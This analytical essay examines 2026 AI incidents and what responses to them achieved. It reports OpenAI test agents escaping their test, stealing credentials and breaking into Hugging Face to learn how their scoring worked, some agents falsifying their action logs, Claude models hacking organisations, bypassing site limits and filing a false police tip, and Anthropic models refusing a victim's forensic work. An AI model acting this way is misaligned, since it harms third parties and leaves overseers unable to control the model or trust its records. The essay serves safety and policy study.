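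Hugging Face was the first to catch the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts through security alerts. The company's staff cut the agents off on July 13, about two days after the agents had entered its main systems. They could have done so sooner. Several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody put them together while it was under way, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report by the consultancy noze. The attack was busiest on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

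Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, a separate alert led OpenAI to its agents, which had by then gained full control of one of its research clusters. The following day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attacker (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

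OpenAI therefore took 11 days to notice that its agents had got out. Once it understood what had happened, it began stopping the tests within hours and told the public within two days. By July 23 it believed it had shut down every version of the main model involved, but it found one more on July 29.

### What the existing plans lacked

OpenAI already had its AI Safety Incident Response Plan when the agents got out. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the break-in. It is now adding clearer rules on when staff must raise an alarm, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or allow it to restart. The rule on stopping tests matters because the test continued after the June alert, even though the monitoring tool had worked and a person had looked into the alert.

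The incident also supports Mengesha's argument that organisations need to coordinate before a crisis. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, but the two companies did not compare their findings until July 20. If they had done so when they first spoke on July 17, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they took over the research cluster. This assumes Hugging Face had found the name by then, which neither company's account makes clear.

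Hugging Face had a different problem when it used AI to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Safeguards against helping attackers had also kept the models from helping the victim. The team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, which it could run on its own computers.

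In this case prevention hindered response directly, without competing for money or making anyone complacent. Better preparation could have avoided the problem. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a model they can run themselves, and to check it, before they need it. AI developers can also approve trusted defenders in advance, as OpenAI has done for Hugging Face since the attack. But strict limits on open-weight models would make Hugging Face's advice harder to follow.

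### How much of the damage response prevented

The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. But the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to cybersecurity tests, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

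Hugging Face's response only partly explains why the damage was small. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack was already winding down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions on July 11 and about half as many on July 12, the day before it cut the agents off. The agents also seem to have avoided destroying anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that whenever they tried a destructive cloud command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Agents trying to cause harm could have done far more in two days, so the limited damage does not prove that a two-day response is fast enough.

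### Claude's actions on real websites

On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude also worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use.

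Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip ended up marked as spam, independently of Anthropic's response, so it probably took up little of detectives' time. If it had seemed believable, they could have spent more than eleven weeks on it before Anthropic warned them.

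OpenAI's admission in July had already prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. One outside partner had built all four tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

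These searches would not necessarily have found the false tip, since a company that searches only for failures like the last one can easily miss a new kind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's searches for models that had escaped from a test environment or exploited a mistake in its setup. Claude Haiku 4.5 had done neither, because its task was to use real websites.

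### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers auditing it with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026 (The Next Web, October 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

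The emergency work was response if the failure is a flaw becoming known before a fix is ready, and prevention if the failure is a wave of break-ins. The defenders had advantages that Hugging Face lacked. They knew what was wrong before any widespread attack, one group of developers could write a fix for everyone, and each website could protect itself without waiting for another company's permission. The case fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that software defenders can keep up with better attack tools, and Project Glasswing pays for this kind of work.

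Five days without mass exploitation is a short time, and some attackers may have gone unnoticed. It is also hard to know how many break-ins there would have been if the large sites had stayed open.

### What the companies changed

The break-in at Hugging Face led to more prevention as well as better response. The table separates changes that companies or news reports linked to an incident from changes that came after one but had no reported link to it.

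| Change | Main purpose | Link to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: serious alerts reach someone within minutes, every day | Response | Direct |
| OpenAI: pause in some training of its latest models | Prevention | Direct |
| OpenAI: more isolated tests, less internet access and stricter alignment requirements | Prevention | Partial; OpenAI also cites the abilities of its coming Astra model |
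| OpenAI: clearer escalation rules and automatic alerts about dangerous behaviour | Response | Direct |
| Anthropic: review of past tests | Response | Direct; OpenAI's incident prompted it |
| Anthropic: monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person | Both | Came after Claude's own break-ins |
| Anthropic: no live internet access in internal evaluations | Prevention | Direct; Claude's actions on websites |
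| Anthropic: better monitoring and more frequent reports on model behaviour | Response | Direct; Claude's actions on websites |
| OpenAI: decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Prevention | Came later; OpenAI cited alignment tests |
| Paris Call: promise to share alerts about serious incidents | Response | Came later |

KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports the last two changes at Anthropic. One of OpenAI's new escalation rules directly addresses the mistake of June 27. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a test continued unless someone made the case for stopping it.

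OpenAI reported that the changes brought significant costs and delays to its research, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Despite the warning, by early September it had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The stricter requirements OpenAI announced in August may have contributed to that decision, but the company cited the model's test results, not the break-in.

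### Did response hide the warning?

OpenAI's repair in early July is the best evidence that a quick response can waste a warning. Responders restored the internal service within about a day, but rebuilding it removed the agents' messages, and testing resumed before the people in charge understood them. Once the service was running, there was less pressure to ask why the agents had taken control of it. A more thorough response, however, would have kept the tests off until someone knew why the agents had done this.

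Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems with little lasting damage, but the attack still had a large effect as a warning. OpenAI had made a few repairs after similar behaviour inside the company in May and June. After the agents attacked another company, OpenAI paused training and Anthropic reviewed its own past tests. Some of the difference is because the attack was more serious than the earlier incidents, but Hugging Face had also announced the attack publicly. If Hugging Face had dealt with it quietly, OpenAI would probably still have found out from its own alert of July 19, but it would have been under much less pressure to explain itself or change anything.

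A good response therefore doesn't have to hide a failure, provided the responders tell people about it. The PHP case could test this further, because the response seems to have worked and outsiders saw little harm. If website owners soon go back to installing updates late, that would support the worry about complacency, but six weeks is too short to tell.

### What the investigators learned

OpenAI (2026) first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. The investigators found that keeping the answers out of the agents' reach would not have been enough to prevent it. Most of the agents on the message board already had the answers by other means, but they believed the scoring system would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's system did not check where answers came from, so the attack could not have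 improved their scores.

The investigation also showed which tasks had caused the trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Nobody could have known from the damage alone that models needed this training, so in this case investigating a failure did inform prevention.

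The lessons are less certain than they sound. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it now uses, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors after the incident to recognise the behaviour seen in it, so they may do worse on a different kind of failure. Nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account of its own response, because the work by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs.

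Future investigations may also be harder. Many agents in the July attack believed the scoring system would read the records of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide what it had done in its own cybersecurity incidents. If more capable agents learn to falsify their records well, companies will lose much of the evidence they need to learn from a failure. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

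### Lawsuits and honest reporting

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The allegation is about prevention, but how OpenAI responded to earlier incidents also matters. OpenAI saw its agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal service in June, so it will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the July attack.

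The public knows about those earlier events largely because OpenAI described them. But the threat of paying damages gives AI companies a reason to withhold details that could help others prevent similar failures. Companies can also refuse to let independent investigators in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

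METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of serious incidents and judge whether a company's planned repairs would address them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader who commented on the forum version of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, suggested that the law should require such investigations after sufficiently severe incidents. The reader's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. American law keeps the board's reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would let investigators publish their findings without deciding the lawsuit, and California could still try to prove its case.
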